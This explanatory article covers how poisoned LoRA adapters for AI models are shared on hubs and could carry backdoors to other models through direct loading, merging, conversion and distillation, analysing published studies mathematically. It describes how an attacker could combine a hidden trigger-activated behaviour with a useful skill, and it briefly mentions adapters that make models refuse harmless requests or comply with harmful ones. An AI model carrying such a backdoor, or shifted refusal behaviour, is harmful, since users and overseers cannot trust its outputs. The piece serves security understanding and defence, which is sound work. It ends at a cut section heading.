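# How poisoned adapters can spread between AI models through shared hubs

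## What adapters are, how they are shared and how one can be poisoned

An adapter is a small file of numbers that changes how a large AI model behaves. It works only when loaded on top of a much bigger model, which it can make write in a certain style, answer questions in a certain field or draw a certain character. People publish adapters on hubs, public sites where anyone can upload or download models. The best known are Civitai, which specialises in image models, and Hugging Face, where the study *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* covers 1.86 million models of all kinds. An uploader can therefore share an adapter that works as described but also hides a harmful behaviour. Users also move adapters between models and mix them, which raises the question of whether the hidden behaviour carries over.

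### From base model to adapter

A language model consists mostly of weights, a very large set of numbers arranged in rectangular tables called matrices. Software turns each fragment of a text into a row of numbers and multiplies that row by one matrix after another, with some other operations in between. The result is a probability for every possible next fragment. In pre-training, developers run the model over an enormous amount of text and gradually adjust the weights until it predicts the text well. Few organisations can afford this, so most others start from an existing pretrained model, called the base model.

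Fine-tuning is further training on a smaller set of examples, such as medical questions with good answers. If it can change every weight, the result is as large as the original model, so a developer with a hundred tasks has to store a hundred complete models. *LoRA* (Hu, Shen and colleagues, 2021) calculates the storage needed for GPT-3, an OpenAI model with 175 billion weights. One copy takes 350 gigabytes, so a hundred take about 35 terabytes.

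An adapter is a small set of weights that a developer trains and stores separately, leaving the base model's weights unchanged. Bottleneck adapters, one of several designs, add small layers that each squeeze the data through a narrow middle. Prompt-based methods such as prefix tuning put trained numbers in front of the user's text, which uses up some of the length that the model can read. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA), proposed by Hu and colleagues, has become the most common design for language models. In *LoRATK*, Liu, Zhong and colleagues (2025) counted adapters for four popular base models and found that more than nine in ten used LoRA.

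### The LoRA formula

Hu and colleagues started from a hypothesis: the change that fine-tuning makes to a weight matrix is simple enough to write as the product of two thin matrices. For a single matrix of the base model,

W' = W + (α/r)BA

Here W is the base model's own matrix, with d rows and k columns, and W' is the adapted model's effective matrix. B has d rows and r columns, and A has r rows and k columns, so their product BA has the same shape as W. The developer chooses the rank r, which is a small whole number, and α, a constant that scales the product. The added term, (α/r)BA, is the weight update ΔW. B contains only zeros at the start of training, so the adapter has no effect at first. Training then changes A and B but not W.

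The formula is easier to picture from the side of the input. Let x be the row of k numbers that arrives at this matrix, written as a column. The output h is

h = Wx + (α/r)BAx

The first term is what the base model would produce without the adapter. In the second, A reduces the k numbers of x to r numbers, and B expands those into d numbers. With a rank of 16, the adapter can react to at most 16 independent features of the input at this point in the network, and can change the output in at most 16 independent directions. Both the advertised skill and any hidden behaviour are subject to this limit. The effect of the change depends on the base model, because the adapter only feeds into later layers that already existed.

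B and A together contain far fewer numbers than the full matrix. *Bayesian Low-rank Adaptation for Large Language Models* (2023) uses 4,096 as its example dimension. A matrix with 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns has 16,777,216 weights. At rank 16, B and A each contain 4,096 × 16 = 65,536 numbers. Their total is 131,072, about 0.8% of the full matrix, and it doubles if the rank doubles.

A real adapter has a pair of thin matrices for each base matrix it changes, and it need not change them all. Hu and colleagues adapted only two kinds of matrix in GPT-3's attention layers, the parts that relate the words of a text to each other. At rank 4, this cut the file for one task from 350 gigabytes to 35 megabytes. For Llama-2-7B, a much smaller model from Meta, *LoRA-as-an-Attack! Piercing LLM Safety Under The Share-and-Play Scenario* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2024) gives a size of 14 gigabytes for the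 model and about 10 megabytes for an adapter, which is small enough to download in seconds.

### What a user downloads

Most language-model adapters on Hugging Face follow the layout of PEFT, the company's free software library for training and loading adapters. Hugging Face's *PEFT checkpoint format* lists three files. The first contains the trained weights, which for LoRA are the matrices A and B, but none of the base model's weights. This file is 6.3 megabytes in an example for a small model in Hugging Face's *PEFT documentation*, and 146 megabytes in an example from Thinking Machines, an AI company. The second is a short configuration file that gives the type of adapter, the rank, α, the kinds of matrix to change and the name of the declared base, meaning the base model for which the uploader made the adapter. The third is a model card, a description for human readers that the software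 does not need.

PEFT's documentation recommends naming an adapter's base model, but requires only the adapter type and the list of matrices. The base model shown on a Hugging Face model page also comes from the uploader. According to Hugging Face's *Model Cards*, the site infers whether the upload is an adapter, a merge, a fine-tuned model or a quantised copy (one with rounded weights, to save memory), unless the uploader specifies this. OWASP's *LLM03:2025 Supply Chain*, a guide from a non-profit organisation for software security, warns that model cards don't guarantee where a model came from. The accuracy of an adapter's lineage, the record of the models and adapters that went into it, therefore depends on its uploaders' honesty and care.

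The weights file normally uses a format called safetensors. Hugging Face made this the default in place of an older format based on pickle, a Python storage method that can run code when someone opens a file. Safetensors protects the user's computer from this, but it doesn't prevent a backdoor in an adapter, because the backdoor consists only of the numbers stored in the file.

Once the files are on disk, there are two ways to use them. One is to keep the adapter separate, so that the software calculates (α/r)BAx alongside the base model's output. Hugging Face's *Parameter-efficient fine-tuning* describes a loader that reads the configuration file to find the declared base model, fetches that model and attaches the adapter. A user can also attach an adapter to a model already in memory. Several adapters can be loaded at once, and the user can switch between them or replace one while the model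 runs.

vLLM, a widely used open-source program for running language models, can serve many people from one copy of the base model by applying a different adapter to each incoming request. If the operator allows it, vLLM can also download an adapter from Hugging Face the first time a request specifies it. vLLM's *LoRA Adapters* warns that loading adapters at run time carries security risks and should not be done in production except in an isolated, fully trusted environment.

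The other way is to fold the adapter into the base model. The user calculates W' once for each matrix, saves the result as an ordinary full model and no longer needs the adapter file. The folded model runs slightly faster, but it takes up as much space as the base model (14 gigabytes, for example) and has no separate adapter to switch off. Hu and colleagues point out that subtracting BA recovers the original W, but this requires having the adapter. Someone who downloads only the folded model has no separate part to inspect or remove.

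### Poisoning, backdoors and triggers

Poisoning means corrupting training data or weights so that the model misbehaves as an attacker wishes. The US standards agency NIST (2025) separates data poisoning, in which the attacker controls some of the training examples, from model poisoning, in which the attacker controls the model's weights. An attacker may well train an adapter on poisoned examples, but for whoever downloads it, this is model poisoning, because they receive the finished weights and not the examples.

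A backdoor is a hidden behaviour that appears only when a particular input, called the trigger, is present. Suppose someone publishes an adapter that writes good recipes, but has trained it to also recommend a made-up brand of custard whenever a question mentions rhubarb. "Rhubarb" is the trigger and the recommendation is the backdoor behaviour. A user who never mentions rhubarb may use the adapter for years without seeing it.

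Two measurements describe how well such an attack works. The attack success rate is the share of triggered inputs on which the backdoor behaviour appears. If a tester asks 200 questions about rhubarb and 180 answers recommend the custard, the rate is 90%. Benign performance is how well the adapter does its advertised task. If tasters give its recipes 73 points out of 100 and give 74 to those from an unpoisoned version, the backdoor has caused almost no loss of quality that a user would notice. A careful tester also counts how often the adapter recommends the custard when nobody has mentioned rhubarb, because an adapter that recommended it in every answer would have an attack success rate of 100% but only an obvious fault, not a backdoor. The unpoisoned version needs the same test, since some behaviours appear occasionally without any attack.

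Triggers can be single words, but researchers have also used long text templates, themes and cues that cross from one language to another. *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of attacks and defences, describes these and suggests thinking of a trigger as a condition on the input. The survey also covers a form of poisoning that has no trigger, which it calls safety alignment drift. After fine-tuning, the model refuses fewer harmful requests in general, or refuses harmless ones. An adapter can cause this too. Drift is easier to find than a backdoor because any broad test of refusals may show it, while a test for a backdoor has to include an input that sets it off.

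### The attacker and the user

Li and colleagues sort attackers by what they can access. Some can insert examples into another party's training data, some can edit a model's weights directly, and some can only send data to a company's fine-tuning service. An attacker who distributes adapters doesn't need access to anyone else's system, only to upload a file and wait for others to download it.

The attack that Liu and colleagues describe in their 2025 paper uses materials that are easy to get: a public base model, a useful adapter that somebody else has already shared, and a set of examples of the unwanted behaviour. The attacker combines the useful skill with the backdoor and publishes the result as any other community member would. The skill must still work, because it is the reason anyone would download the file.

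Liu and colleagues also use this to answer an old objection to research on backdoors in language models, which is that nobody would download a complete model from a stranger when Meta, Alibaba and others offer tested ones for free. With an adapter, the user keeps a base model from a known maker and adds a few megabytes to it, and trying another adapter takes about a minute. There is also no equivalent of Meta among adapter makers, because users want too many different things. The paper's main example is role-playing, where people want a model to speak as one of countless fictional characters. The only adapter available for a given character may well come from a stranger.

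The argument is plausible, though the evidence for it is indirect. Liu and colleagues cite the number of adapters on Hugging Face, discussions on public forums and demand for software that swaps adapters quickly, but they did not study how users decide what to trust. The contrast with full models may also be weaker than they describe. OWASP notes that merged models have topped a well-known public ranking of language models, which suggests that a full model can attract attention through its scores even without a famous maker.

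A familiar name is not complete protection either. In OWASP's scenarios, an attacker may take over a supplier's account, open an account with a similar name, or get inside a supplier and tamper with an adapter before its release. Adapters also travel outside the hubs. Red Hat's *LoRA backdoor threat* (2026) mentions proposed changes to a software project, container images (packages that bundle a program with everything it needs to run) and cloud storage. These are ordinary channels in which a small weights file attracts little notice. Red Hat adds that nobody scans or signs adapter files as they would other software, but this is a sweeping claim, and the company sells a platform for managing such risks.

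After the upload, the attacker cannot make anyone download the adapter or type the trigger, as Liu and colleagues acknowledge. In its chapter on predictive models, NIST classes backdoors as the only attacks that require control over both the training data and the inputs at the time of use. The uploader of an adapter controls only the training data, so the trigger must be something that users will write of their own accord. Yet NIST also notes that a trigger has to be rare in normal use, or people will become suspicious. Rhubarb is a fair compromise. A nonsense word would stay hidden better, but it would almost never activate the backdoor unless the attacker had some other way to get it into the conversation.

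The attacker does not control how the adapter is used either. A user may round the base model's weights to save memory, run several adapters together, or choose a different base model from the declared one. An operator of vLLM can apply an adapter to only some of the matrices it was made for.

### Three routes to another model

An adapter can reach a model other than the one it was made for through direct loading, conversion or merging. These methods differ in what happens to the numbers in the adapter file.

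In direct loading, the user attaches an unchanged adapter file to a base model other than the one it was trained on. This is possible when the matrices in both models have matching names and shapes, as they often do in a base model and its developer's chat-tuned version. In 2024, Liu and colleagues loaded Llama-2 adapters onto Llama-2-chat in this way to see whether skills and backdoors would carry over. An adapter's declared base model does not prevent a user from attaching it to a different model already in memory. In vLLM, the operator picks the base model, and the field for an adapter's base is optional and mainly for display. Some suppliers give stricter advice. Nebius, a cloud company, tells users in its guide *Merging LoRA Adapters* to use the exact base model on which the adapter was trained.

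Conversion produces new numbers. Somebody computes or trains a new version of the adapter to fit another base model, perhaps one whose matrices have other dimensions, so that the old file would not load at all. A backdoor survives this only if the procedure reproduces it along with the useful skill. The person who does the converting need not know that it exists. (Hugging Face's documentation also uses "convert" for rewriting an adapter in another file format. The base model stays the same there, and so does the behaviour.)

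Merging combines the weights of several adapters, or of an adapter and its base model, into one. In the simplest case the user adds up the weight updates of two adapters, each multiplied by a number that sets its share:

ΔW(merged) = w₁ΔW₁ + w₂ΔW₂

People merge adapters to get two skills at once, such as recipes and good French. If the recipe adapter has the rhubarb backdoor, part of its weight update ends up in the French-speaking version too. An attacker can also merge one ready-made backdoor into many useful adapters without training each of them, a method Liu and colleagues studied in 2025. The base model often stays the same, but the merged version gets a new name and a new uploader, and its page mentions the poisoned adapter only if that uploader lists it.

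An adapter can spread by several of these routes in turn. A hobbyist might load the recipe adapter onto a conversational model, find that it works, merge it with a French adapter, fold the result into the base model and publish the combined model. A second person could then train a new adapter on top of that model. Nobody after the first uploader has to mean any harm, and the last user doesn't have the first uploader's adapter file to examine.

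In retraining, which is not a form of transfer, the attacker uses the poisoned examples to train a new adapter on a second base model. If this succeeds, it shows that the attack recipe works on more than one model. It doesn't show that a backdoor in the first adapter would survive a move to the second model, because nothing from the first file was used. Retraining also requires someone with the poisoned examples to repeat the work for every new base model, whereas with the other three, an unsuspecting user can spread the backdoor.

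## Why an adapter works on one base model and fails on another

Direct loading can fail in two ways. The matrices in the file may not fit the new base model, which causes an error. Or they may fit but no longer have the effect they had on the original model, and the user gets no warning.

### Fitting the file to the model

Hugging Face's loading example for PEFT advises users to load the base model in the same way as for training, but only in a code comment. The loader matches names in the adapter file to names in the model and copies the numbers in. If a matrix in the file has 4,096 columns and the matching one in the model has 3,072, loading stops. In a user's error report on Hugging Face's forum, *Size Mismatch when loading Lora Adapter for Phi3*, one matrix in the adapter file was empty, and PEFT stopped with an error even though it was running in a mode that ignores missing or surplus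 names. In that mode, an adapter made for a model with 32 layers could partly load onto a similar one with 28, leaving out the adapter's last four layers.

Successive generations of a model can differ too much for an adapter to carry over. *Heirloom* (2026), a paper on personal adapters on phones, describes an adapter for Qwen3-1.7B, a small model from Alibaba. The newer base model has fewer layers, and three quarters of them use a different kind of attention with different matrices. It also assigns different numbers to fragments of text. Most of the old adapter has nowhere to attach, so neither its skill nor any backdoor can transfer to the new model unless someone converts it.

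### Reading one direction and writing another

At each matrix, the model's internal activity is a column of numbers x, which one can picture as an arrow in a space with thousands of dimensions. To a first approximation, a feature of the text, such as the mention of rhubarb, corresponds to a particular direction in that space. The simplest possible adapter has rank 1, so that B is a single column b and A is a single row aᵀ. With the scaling constant folded into b, its weight update is

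ΔW = b aᵀ

and the change it makes to the matrix's output is

ΔW x = b (aᵀx)

The number aᵀx measures how far x points along a, and the adapter adds b, multiplied by that number, to the output. In the rhubarb example, a would be the direction that represents rhubarb at this point in the model, and b would be a direction that makes later layers favour the made-up brand of custard. An adapter of rank 16 adds together the outputs of 16 such pairs.

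Now suppose a user loads the same file onto a second model, where rhubarb corresponds to a slightly different direction a′ and the push towards custard to b′. If all four arrows have length 1, the part of the original effect that remains is

(aᵀa′) × (bᵀb′) = cos(angle between a and a′) × cos(angle between b and b′)

If both directions have turned by 20 degrees, each cosine is about 0.94, so the adapter keeps about 88% of its effect (0.94 × 0.94 = 0.88). The part of b that no longer lines up with b′ also pushes the output in a direction perpendicular to b′, with about 32% of the strength of the original effect. If both directions have turned by 45 degrees, half of the effect remains, and at 60 degrees a quarter remains.

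The cosine between two unrelated directions in 4,096 dimensions is typically about 1/√4,096 = 1/64 in size. The product of two such cosines is about 1/4,096, or 0.0002, and is as likely to be negative as positive. An adapter therefore loses its intended effect on an unrelated model. It still responds to whatever that model happens to represent along a by adding b, whatever b means there, so it tends to act as noise.

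The same calculation applies to an adapter's useful skill and to its backdoor. But the two may use different pairs of directions, and the second model may have rotated some pairs more than others, so one could survive the move without the other. If a recipe adapter still writes good recipes on a new model, that doesn't show whether its backdoor still works. This is an inference from the algebra, and only experiments with poisoned adapters can test it.

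The picture covers one matrix and is linear, while a real adapter changes dozens or hundreds of matrices with non-linear steps between them. Each layer receives input that earlier parts of the adapter have already altered, so errors can add up or cancel. The model then chooses a word by comparing the scores of the alternatives. Losing 12% of the push may make no difference if the custard brand's score was far ahead, but it may remove the behaviour completely if the score was barely ahead.

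In *ReLoRA*, Xu, Xu and colleagues (2026) trained adapters on Llama-3.1-8B, then trained the base model further on OpenOrca, a set of instructions and answers. They then combined the change in the base model with each old adapter. With both at normal strength, accuracy on 20News, a test of sorting news posts by topic, was 35.6%. Multiplying the adapter by 1.9 and the base model's change by 0.6 raised it to 77.2%. Similar adjustments raised accuracy on MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge, from 52.4% to 73.4%. So a skill that seems mostly lost can still be present at too low a strength. The same could be true of a backdoor, in which case a user who turns up a weak adapter to recover a skill might also restore the backdoor.

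### Models with a common parent

How much the directions differ between two models depends mainly on whether the models share a parent. Fine-tuning starts from the parent's weights and usually changes them only slightly, so a direction that represents rhubarb in the parent still roughly represents it in the child. Models pre-trained separately start from different random weights, and nothing in their training forces them to use the same direction for the same concept.

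Two models can compute the same thing using different internal directions. If someone swaps the 5th and 900th numbers of a model's internal activity everywhere and rearranges all the weights to match, the model still gives exactly the same answers. But an adapter made for the old arrangement now reads the 5th number where it should read the 900th. Separately trained models differ in far more complicated ways, so similar abilities and matching weight shapes are weak evidence that an adapter will work.

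In *PortLLM*, Khan, Li and colleagues (2024) tested loading adapters directly between closely related models. They trained adapters on Mistral-7B, trained the base model further on OpenOrca, and attached the old adapters to the updated model. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, the updated model scored 87.46% without an adapter, 90.24% with the old adapter and 90.67% with a newly trained one. Since even the new adapter added only about three points, this test had little room to show a loss. There was more room on SST-2, a test of recognising positive and negative film reviews, where the updated model scored 82.91% without an adapter, 96.10% with the old one and 96.22% with a new one. On the school mathematics test GSM8K, the old adapter scored higher than the new one, at 41.32% against 34.95%.

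Khan and colleagues also offer a mathematical explanation, which is weaker than their experiments. They show that the difference between the old and new adapters is at least 79 times smaller, by one measure of size, than the weights of the whole adapted model. But an adapter is also tiny compared with the whole model, so the same reasoning would let one neglect the adapter altogether, and it plainly matters. The relevant comparison is between the difference and the adapter.

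Direct loading worked less well in another experiment by Xu and colleagues. They trained Llama-3.1-8B further on biomedical papers, Amazon reviews, computer science papers and news articles, in that order, and after each stage tested an adapter made for the original model. The adapter always performed worse than it had on the original model, but better than using no adapter. Of the four stages, it did best after the last. Xu and colleagues suggest this is because news resembles the text Meta originally trained the model on. If so, the number of updates since an adapter's release doesn't reliably predict whether it will still work.

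*Efficient Model Development through Fine-tuning Transfer* (2025) gives a more exact condition. It studies transferring the whole weight change from fine-tuning, not only a LoRA adapter, for example from Llama 3.0 to Llama 3.1. Controlled experiments on successive stages of another model, OLMo 2, suggested that this works best when the two models lie in a linearly connected region, meaning that every point on the straight line between their weights is also a working model. Models from a recent common parent often meet this condition, while separately trained ones generally don't.

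Moving weight changes between related models is already common. *GIFT* (2026) lists methods that add the changes from chat tuning to a specialised model, carry changes from one version to the next, or train an update on a base model and add it to the chat-tuned version. *Pre-training interventions, ex post facto* (2026) describes an update of this last kind, which makes a model treat particular statements as true. The training data also include ordinary text, so adding the whole update carries over whatever the model learned from that text. A second version of the method removes this by subtracting the change from a control run on the ordinary text alone. A backdoor should carry over in the same way, because addition moves the whole update, and the user of a poisoned adapter has no clean control run to subtract.

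### Projecting an adapter into a new model

Several conversion methods try to correct for the turned directions without any further training. They rely on the singular value decomposition (SVD), which writes any matrix as a sum of read-and-write pairs:

W = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + … = UΣVᵀ

Each term in the matrix's singular value decomposition takes the input's component along a direction v, multiplies it by a strength σ, and outputs the result along a direction u. The terms are ordered from strongest to weakest. The columns of U are the output directions, the columns of V are the input directions, and Σ contains the strengths. The input directions are all at right angles to each other, as are the output directions. Each set spans a singular subspace of the matrix.

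Farhadzadeh, Das and colleagues (2025), in *LoRA-X*, restrict the adapter before they train it. Its weight update has the form

ΔW = Ũ ΔΣ Ṽᵀ

where Ũ and Ṽ hold the strongest directions of the base model's own matrix, 320 in most of the experiments. Training changes only the 320 strengths in ΔΣ. The adapter can make an existing connection stronger or weaker, but it can't add a new one. To move it to a target model with matrices of the same size, Farhadzadeh and colleagues project it onto the target's directions:

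ΔW(target) = UₜUₜᵀ ΔW VₜVₜᵀ

Here Uₜ and Vₜ come from the target's matrix. The projection keeps whatever lies within the target's singular subspace and removes the rest. If the two models have different numbers of layers, the method first pairs layers with similar subspaces and skips layers without a good match.

The main tests used image models, with adapters for styles such as origami. Farhadzadeh and colleagues moved a style called BlueFire from Stable Diffusion v1.5 to a smaller version they had made from it. On HPSv2, an automatic score for image quality and fit to the prompt, the converted adapter scored 0.307, and one trained directly on the smaller model scored 0.296. An ordinary LoRA adapter of rank 32 fell from 0.315 to 0.247 after the same projection. The method also worked between two stages of TinyLlama, a small language model, where the converted adapter did slightly better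 than the trained one. The models in each of these pairs were closely related. The difficulty of moving an adapter, measured on a scale from 0 to 1, stayed below 0.5 within each family of image models and was higher between families.

The projection has no effect if a target matrix is square and all its strengths are above zero. The matrix's directions then span the entire space, so UₜUₜᵀ and VₜVₜᵀ change nothing and the "converted" adapter is an exact copy of the original. For such matrices, LoRA-X's better results must come from the restriction during training. Less can be lost when moving an adapter that only adjusts connections shared by both models.

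The restriction could have two opposite effects on a backdoor, though Farhadzadeh and colleagues tested neither. It may make a backdoor harder to insert, because training can't create a new link between a trigger and a behaviour within a single matrix. But training might still build a backdoor from small adjustments across many layers. Such a backdoor would use the same shared connections as the style, so it should move to a related model just as well.

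Few adapters on hubs have this special form. A second method from the same group, ProLoRA, is meant for ordinary ones. Farhadzadeh, Das and colleagues (2025), in *Zero-Shot Adaptation of Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning in Diffusion Models*, first split the adapter's update in two:

ΔW ≈ ΔW(subspace) + ΔW(nullspace)

The subspace part reads and writes directions that the source matrix uses, and the nullspace part reads and writes the unused ones. ProLoRA projects the subspace part onto the target's used directions and the nullspace part onto its unused ones, then adds the results. The split is only approximate because it leaves out any part that reads a used direction and writes an unused one, or the reverse. A square matrix with no zero strengths has no unused directions, so in that case the formula again returns a plain copy.

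Farhadzadeh and colleagues compared ProLoRA with copying the adapter, which is close to loading it directly. SSD-1B is a smaller model derived from the image model SDXL and lacks some of SDXL's layers, so copying an adapter to SSD-1B meant choosing a matching layer for each part of the adapter.

| Test | No adapter | Copied | Converted | Trained on the target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Particular objects, SDXL to SSD-1B (image similarity, higher is better) | 0.352 | 0.475 | 0.501 | 0.539 |
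| Origami style, SDXL to SSD-1B (distance from the trained adapter's style, lower is better) | 0.239 | 0.166 | 0.025 | reference |
| Restaurant descriptions, TinyLlama (word overlap, higher is better) | not given | 0.763 | 0.788 | 0.788 |
| Dialogue summaries, TinyLlama (word overlap, higher is better) | not given | 0.321 | 0.343 | 0.346 |

For particular objects, copying alone recovered about two thirds of the benefit of a trained adapter, and conversion recovered about four fifths. For the origami style, copying recovered about 30% and conversion about 90%. How much an adapter loses when moved between the same two models therefore depends on what it does.

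Repeated conversion can add losses. Farhadzadeh and colleagues transferred adapters for three styles from Stable Diffusion v1.5 to a smaller version of that model, once directly and once through a third model. The indirect transfer nearly doubled the distance from the trained style for origami, from 0.0025 to 0.0045, but hardly affected the other two styles. An adapter converted several times may therefore be weakened or remain almost intact.

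What ProLoRA should do to a backdoor follows from the fact that projection is linear. Write the update of a poisoned adapter as S + D, where S produces the skill and D the backdoor, and call the conversion P. Then

P(S + D) = P(S) + P(D)

The calculation treats the backdoor, D, and the skill, S, in the same way. D would shrink more than S only if it lay in directions that the two models share less. A converter that kept only the subspace part of an adapter would lose a backdoor that lay mostly in the nullspace part, but ProLoRA keeps both parts. Successful transfer of the skill is therefore some reason to expect that the backdoor transferred too. This is also an inference, because the experiments used only clean adapters.

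### Converting between model families

Cross-LoRA attempts the harder task of moving an adapter between separately trained language models with matrices of different sizes. Xia, Liao and colleagues (2025), in *Cross-LoRA*, begin with a truncated SVD of each base matrix, which keeps only the strongest directions, 320 in the main configuration. They then align the source's directions with the target's and use the alignment to carry the adapter across. In outline, this amounts to

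C = Uₛᵀ ΔW Vₛ

ΔW(target) = Uₜ C Vₜᵀ

The small table C records how strongly the adapter links each of the source's read directions to each of its written directions. The second formula sets up the same links between the target's directions. (The formula printed in the paper uses the aligned directions in both steps, which is possible only if the two models' matrices have the same size.)

The alignment is the weak point. Xia and colleagues look for the linear map that brings the source's directions as close as possible to the target's. The method never keeps more directions than a matrix has dimensions, so a perfect fit always exists. That map matches the source's strongest direction to the target's strongest, the second to the second, and so on. Because any two models can be fitted perfectly this way, a perfect fit is no evidence that the matched directions have the same meaning.

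In the LoRA-X experiments, Farhadzadeh and colleagues tried a similar shortcut, attaching the learned strengths to the target model's own directions in order. This cut the quality score from 0.307 to 0.124 between Stable Diffusion v1.5 and its smaller version, but made almost no difference between SDXL and SSD-1B. Matching by order can evidently work for some pairs of related models, but there is less reason to expect it to work across families.

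Xia and colleagues tested Llama-3.2-3B, Gemma-2-2B and two sizes of Qwen2.5 on four sets of multiple-choice questions. They report that converted adapters improved on the base models by an average of 0.848%, compared with 0.976% for adapters trained on the target model. But the sixteen results listed in the paper average 0.67% and 1.32%, respectively. Twelve of the sixteen converted adapters changed accuracy by 0.3% or less in either direction, as would also be expected if they had no effect.

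The results are most informative where a trained adapter made a clear difference. On HellaSwag, a test of choosing the most sensible continuation of a passage, training raised Llama's accuracy from 56.6% to 60.9%, while conversion raised it only to 56.7%. On the harder of two sets of school science questions, conversion recovered nearly all the gain. The base model scored 68.4%, the trained adapter 70.8% and the converted adapter 70.7%. However, the converted adapter's gain is only about 23 questions in 1,000, so chance may explain part of it. Xia and colleagues attribute weak transfers to differences in design, such as the type of attention. Yet conversion from Gemma to Llama, which differ in design, produced a gain of 2.63%, more than the 1.66% from the smaller Qwen model to Llama.

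Judging a conversion by what it does to the weights can also mislead. Xia and colleagues argue that 320 directions are enough because they account for over 99% of a base matrix by a standard measure of size, but that figure describes the base model's weights, not the adapter's. *DART* (2026), on moving adapters between video models, argues more broadly that preserving an update's rank or size through a change of coordinates does not show that its effect has survived.

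A backdoor should survive this kind of conversion no better than the skill does, though the two may not survive equally well. If the converted adapter does nothing useful, the backdoor has probably been lost too, and the user has little reason to keep the file. If the skill has clearly transferred, the formula P(S + D) = P(S) + P(D) applies again because Cross-LoRA is also linear in the adapter, so the backdoor is converted along with the skill. Differences between model families make a backdoor less likely to survive, but they do not selectively remove malicious behaviour.

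### Copying the behaviour instead of the weights

Distillation avoids the problem of mismatched directions. One model, the teacher, answers a set of questions, and another, the student, learns to give the same answers. Only text passes between them, so the two models can have entirely different matrices.

In *Trans-LoRA*, Wang, Ghosh and colleagues (2024) use this to convert adapters when the original training data are no longer available. When they train the first adapter, they also train a discriminator, a model that judges whether a question looks like one from the original data. Later, the new base model writes questions modelled on five saved examples, and the discriminator filters out the unrealistic ones. The old base model with its adapter answers the rest, and a new adapter for the new base model is trained on these answers. They usually used 250 questions, and each conversion took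 about ten hours on one graphics card, compared with minutes for the projection methods.

Wang and colleagues tried this on 86 tasks with models from the Llama-2 and Gemma families. On 27 reasoning tasks, the smaller Llama-2 scored 43.32% with its adapter. The larger Llama-2 scored 37.85% without an adapter and 43.41% with the converted adapter. Gemma, which has a different maker, scored 37.75% alone and 45.41% with an adapter converted from Llama-2. Distillation therefore transferred adapters between families far more convincingly than Cross-LoRA did. Some of the improvement may not come from the old adapter, though. On GSM8K, the teacher scored only 19.64% and Gemma alone scored 40.64%, yet Gemma scored 42.30% with the converted adapter.

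The choice of questions mattered a great deal. Wang and colleagues repeated the transfer between the two Llama-2 models with other inputs:

| Text used for distillation | Accuracy on the 27 tasks |
|---|---|
| None (new base model alone) | 37.85% |
| Random Wikipedia text | 37.32% |
| The five saved examples only | 39.82% |
| Generated questions, unfiltered | 41.95% |
| Generated questions, filtered | 43.41% |

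The skill didn't transfer at all when the inputs were random Wikipedia text. The teacher had the skill, but those inputs didn't elicit it.

The same should be true of a backdoor, which by definition appears only when its trigger does. Suppose one recipe question in 1,000 mentions rhubarb. The chance that none of 250 generated questions mentions it is 0.999²⁵⁰, or about 78%, and in that case the student's training data contains no answer recommending the custard. If one question in 50 mentions rhubarb, that chance falls below 1%, and the data would contain about five poisoned answers. Distillation would therefore tend not to copy backdoors with rare triggers but might copy those with common ones, though five examples in 250 may not be enough to teach the behaviour.

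This protection could be weaker in two cases. The method depends on a discriminator and saved examples from the original training. If the person who poisoned the adapter supplies both, questions with the trigger may count as realistic and pass the filter more often. A poisoned adapter could also make the model refuse less in general, which involves no trigger and so could affect the teacher's answers to many ordinary questions. Wang and colleagues did not study either case, and they left the safety of the output to the makers of the base models.

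### Using a foreign adapter as a starting point

A user who has training data for a new task can use even a rough conversion as a starting point for further training. In the ProLoRA experiments, Farhadzadeh and colleagues trained a converted adapter on SSD-1B for 250 steps and got an image similarity of 0.524, close to the 0.539 they got after 1,000 steps from a random start. Shorter training gives people a reason to build on strangers' adapters even when direct loading fails.

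Dinh, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *GRAFT*, do this for Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a related model that also handles images. Their explanation of why an old adapter misfires is the one given above: it learned to read the activity of one model, and further training on images has changed that activity in the other. But they correct for it by measuring the activity itself, not by comparing weights. They feed the same 461 pieces of text to both models and record what arrives at each point. A regression then finds the matrix T for which

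XₜT ≈ Xₛ

where Xₜ is the activity in the target model and Xₛ the activity in the source. T translates the target's activity back into a form that the adapter can read. In the adapter, this means replacing A with ATᵀ and leaving B as it is.

The correction applies only to the reading side. In the earlier example with two turns of 20 degrees, a perfect T would restore the first factor to 1, raising the remaining effect from 0.88 to 0.94. Training on the new task has to correct the rest. Dinh and colleagues train both A and B for eight epochs (passes through the data) with T fixed, then fold T into A to produce an ordinary adapter for the new model.

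On ten text tasks, this gave an average accuracy of 83.3%, compared with 82.2% for adapters trained from a random start. The largest gain was 4.6 points, on a test of whether a question about a story can be answered, and one task lost about a point. Some of the gain may come from larger adapters, because the random adapters all had rank 16, while the public ones kept their own ranks, from 8 to 128. Dinh and colleagues report accuracy only after the new training, so the results don't show how well the translated adapters worked before it.

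Whether a backdoor survives here should depend on whether the new training disturbs it. For a single pair ΔW = b aᵀ, let e be the correction needed at the matrix's output. Each training example changes b in proportion to (aᵀx)e and a in proportion to (bᵀe)x. Suppose that a is aligned with the direction for rhubarb and that the new data has no component in that direction. Then aᵀx is zero and b doesn't change. The row a changes only along directions orthogonal to the one for rhubarb, so the response to the trigger stays the same.

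In this idealised case, retraining leaves the backdoor untouched because the new training data never activates it. Real inputs overlap, so retraining would probably change some of the backdoor's response, and a long enough run on varied data might overwrite it. Many training recipes also use weight decay, which shrinks all the trained weights, including those the new task doesn't need, but Dinh and colleagues did not use it. Retraining is a less dependable way to remove a backdoor than distillation with clean questions because only retraining starts with the poisoned weights.

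Dinh and colleagues' method of choosing a starting adapter adds another risk. They collected 28 public text adapters and had a language model summarise each one's model card. For a new task, the system picks the adapter whose summary is most similar to the task's description, without examining any weights. A poisoned adapter with an accurate description of its useful skill would be as eligible as a clean one. Each newly trained adapter joins the library as a possible starting point for later tasks, although none of the reported runs selected one. The library records which adapter each new one started from, so someone who discovered a poisoned adapter could find the adapters derived from it.

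## Experiments on putting a backdoor into an adapter

An adapter can spread a backdoor only if its few weights can hold both the backdoor and the advertised skill. Researchers had put backdoors into complete models long before adapters became popular, and the experiments on adapters build on that work.

### From shared models to poisoned data

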